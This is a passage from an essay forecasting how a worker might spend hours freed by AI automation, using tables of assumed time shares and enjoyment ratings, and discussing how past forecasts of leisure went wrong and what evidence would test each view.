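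Some paid work might survive even if machines did everything better. In *What will remain for people to do*, Susskind gives three reasons. Leaving some tasks to people can be efficient because it frees machines for what they do best. People may prefer a human performer, as they do in chess, although computers have long played better. And people may insist that a human make certain moral decisions. But he warns that the tasks left for people may not pay enough to live on.

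In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), the outcome depends on whether human thinking remains essential to production. If it does, its scarcity limits what AI can add, and inequality rises at first but eventually falls back toward its old level. If AI can completely replace human thinking, people might still run their own economy alongside the AI one, using machines and buildings they own, as long as AI systems respect their property.

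*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that growth forecasts differ largely because AI researchers expect AI to match people at most tasks and most economists don't. But in a survey by Karger and colleagues, experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. The economists gave the fastest scenario only a 14 percent chance, which probably looks too low given AI's progress since the survey closed in February 2026. But even assuming that scenario, most of them expected over half of adults to be in the labor force in 2050.

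There is a strong case for expecting a break with the past if AI becomes a cheap substitute for people at nearly every task, including new ones, and people have another source of income. Neither has happened yet. The break would also mainly be in how many hours people work. How they spend their free time probably depends more on money, health and friends than on why they are free, so evidence from earlier cases can still help forecast their activities.

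### One forecast worked out

Suppose a payroll clerk goes from 40 paid hours a week to 15. In the first version, she chooses this and her total income stays the same. In the model above, she would choose this if her hourly wage fell to three-eighths of its old level and outside payments replaced her lost earnings.

The next step is to divide her 25 freed hours among activities, using a low and a high marginal share for each. These shares are assumptions, loosely based on the Japanese reform, the Great Recession, work from home and how full-time workers spend their weekends.

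| Activity | Assumed share of freed time | Extra hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Home production and care | 6–50% | 1.5–12.5 |
| Sleep and personal care | 10–34% | 2.5–8.5 |
| Television, games and other screens | 10–44% | 2.5–11 |
| Socializing | 0–20% | 0–5 |
| Study and volunteering | 0–12% | 0–3 |
| Other leisure | 4–20% | 1–5 |

The forecast also assumes that the shares measured when people gained a couple of hours a week will hold for a gain of 25 hours, and that no new activity will take up the time. The ranges are wide, but they still rule out some outcomes. For example, she would spend most of her new time on study only if she behaved very differently from the people in those earlier cases.

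In the second version, her employer cuts her hours without changing her hourly pay, and she loses five-eighths of her income with nothing to replace it. She would probably cook, mend and shop around more. Economists' estimates of the share of lost work hours that went to home production in American recessions range from about 30 to 75 percent, which for her would be 7.5 to 19 hours a week. But poverty doesn't always have this effect, since few of the unemployed men in Marienthal did much housework.

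In the third version, her employer also imposes the cut, but outside payments keep her income the same. She may look for another job, and her days off may not match her friends'. She could spend none of the freed time socializing if everyone she knows is at work, or as much as five hours if the whole town gets the same days off.

The fourth version adds a new product to the first, perhaps an AI companion or an endless personalized drama. The product takes up 10 percent of the freed hours in its first year and five points more each year, reaching 40 percent, or ten hours a week, in the seventh. The other uses of freed time shrink in proportion. Ten hours a week is about 86 minutes a day, close to what people already spend on social media. If growth stopped in the third year, the product would take up five hours a week. If it continued to the eleventh, the product would take up 15 hours.

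These are middle guesses for each version:

| Extra hours a week | Chosen, income kept | Income lost | Imposed, income kept | New product, seventh year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home production and care | 5 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Sleep and personal care | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Existing screens | 7.5 | 6 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| New product | – | – | – | 10 |
| Socializing | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Study, volunteering, job search | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
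| Other leisure | 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.4 |

### Whether she is better off

The answer depends on whether a forecaster goes by her choices, her feelings from moment to moment or her judgment of her life.

To estimate feelings, suppose she rates paid work at 7 out of 10 and home production at 6, close to the American averages of 1985. The other ratings are invented: 7.5 for screens and the new product, 8.5 for socializing, 8 for other leisure, and 7 for study and sleep. Replacing work with the activities in the table then changes her average enjoyment of the freed hours as follows:

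| Version | Judged by choice | Change in enjoyment | Likely judgment of her life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen, income kept | Better off | +0.3 | Little change |
| Income lost | Probably worse off | −0.2 | Worse |
| Imposed, income kept | Unclear | +0.2 | Perhaps worse |
| New product | Better off | +0.4 | Unclear |

The first and third versions differ little in how she spends her time or how much she enjoys it. But as with the German retirees, having no choice could leave her less satisfied with life. Her remaining 15 hours of work might prevent some of that drop, since most groups in the British survey did about as well on one day's work a week as on five.

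The new product looks like an improvement, judged by either her choices or her enjoyment. But a rating of 7 instead of 7.5 for the product would put enjoyment in this version below the first. The improvement could also be small. If each hour with the product is worth $1 to $4 more to her than the next best thing, as implied by the prices Facebook users ask to give it up, ten hours a week are worth $520 to $2,080 a year. And if she uses it mainly because all her friends do, she might pay to have it disappear.

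### How such forecasts go wrong

The clerk's forecast repeats several mistakes of the old ones, including extending a trend far beyond the evidence. For example, it gives sleep 20 percent of the 25 hours, or 43 more minutes every night, which she may not want. Forecasters of the 1950s similarly extended the fall in working hours, and Amodei's warning about jobs relies on AI progress continuing to compound.

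Averages can also hide who gains the time. An average of 15 hours could mean that everyone works 15 hours, or that three people in eight work 40 and the other five have no job. Keynes imagined something like the first, but the economists' forecast is closer to the second. Their 1.6 hours per adult would mean that about 4 adults in 100 leave the labor force and the rest work as before. According to Karger and colleagues, Korinek and Juelfs recommended an uneven path in a 2022 paper, with people who produce little and don't much value having a job stopping work first.

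The ranges leave room for a forecaster's own tastes. A music lover could give "other leisure" five hours instead of four, assume people would spend that time playing the violin, and still be within the evidence. Keynes hoped for an "art of life", Gabor hoped for people with something of Mozart's temperament, and Hassabis mentions art, extreme sports and the stars, but none of them predicted more time on chores such as laundry. Diaries of people who already have free time, such as retirees, are a better starting point than hobbies the forecaster admires.

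The first three versions also leave out products that nobody has invented yet. A forecaster in 1930 who divided up Americans' future leisure would have had no row for television, which later took about half of it. A forecast can still include a row for unknown products with a wide range, perhaps from nothing to 60 percent of the freed hours. That would rightly make the other rows less certain.

### Results that would count against each side

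A rise in unemployment would settle little by itself, since forecasters in the 1980s mistook one for a permanent shortage of work.

A large, lasting fall in paid work among people aged 25 to 54, say by a third within ten years, would be evidence against the view that the hours will fill up again, if output grew quickly and there was no recession. The evidence would be stronger if typical wages also fell over the same period and new industries hired almost nobody. Evidence against Kapoor and colleagues' claim about pace could come sooner, if hospitals, schools and courts handed most of their work to AI within two or three years of AI becoming able to do it.

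The view that expects a break would look wrong if typical hourly pay kept up with output for a decade after AI became able to do nearly every task as well and as cheaply as people. Its claim about other income needs a separate test. If people with a permanent income close to their old salary could earn only low wages but still chose to work 35 hours a week, they would have to want more from work than money. The American guaranteed-income experiment can't test this, because it paid far less than a full salary and ended after three years.

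The economists' forecasts for 2030 provide only a weak early check. Overall, they expect 61 percent of adults to be in the labor force that year, compared with about 59 percent in the fastest scenario. A few more retirements than expected could account for much of that difference. Pay and hours among people aged 25 to 54 would be more informative, as would the share of their income that doesn't come from a job.
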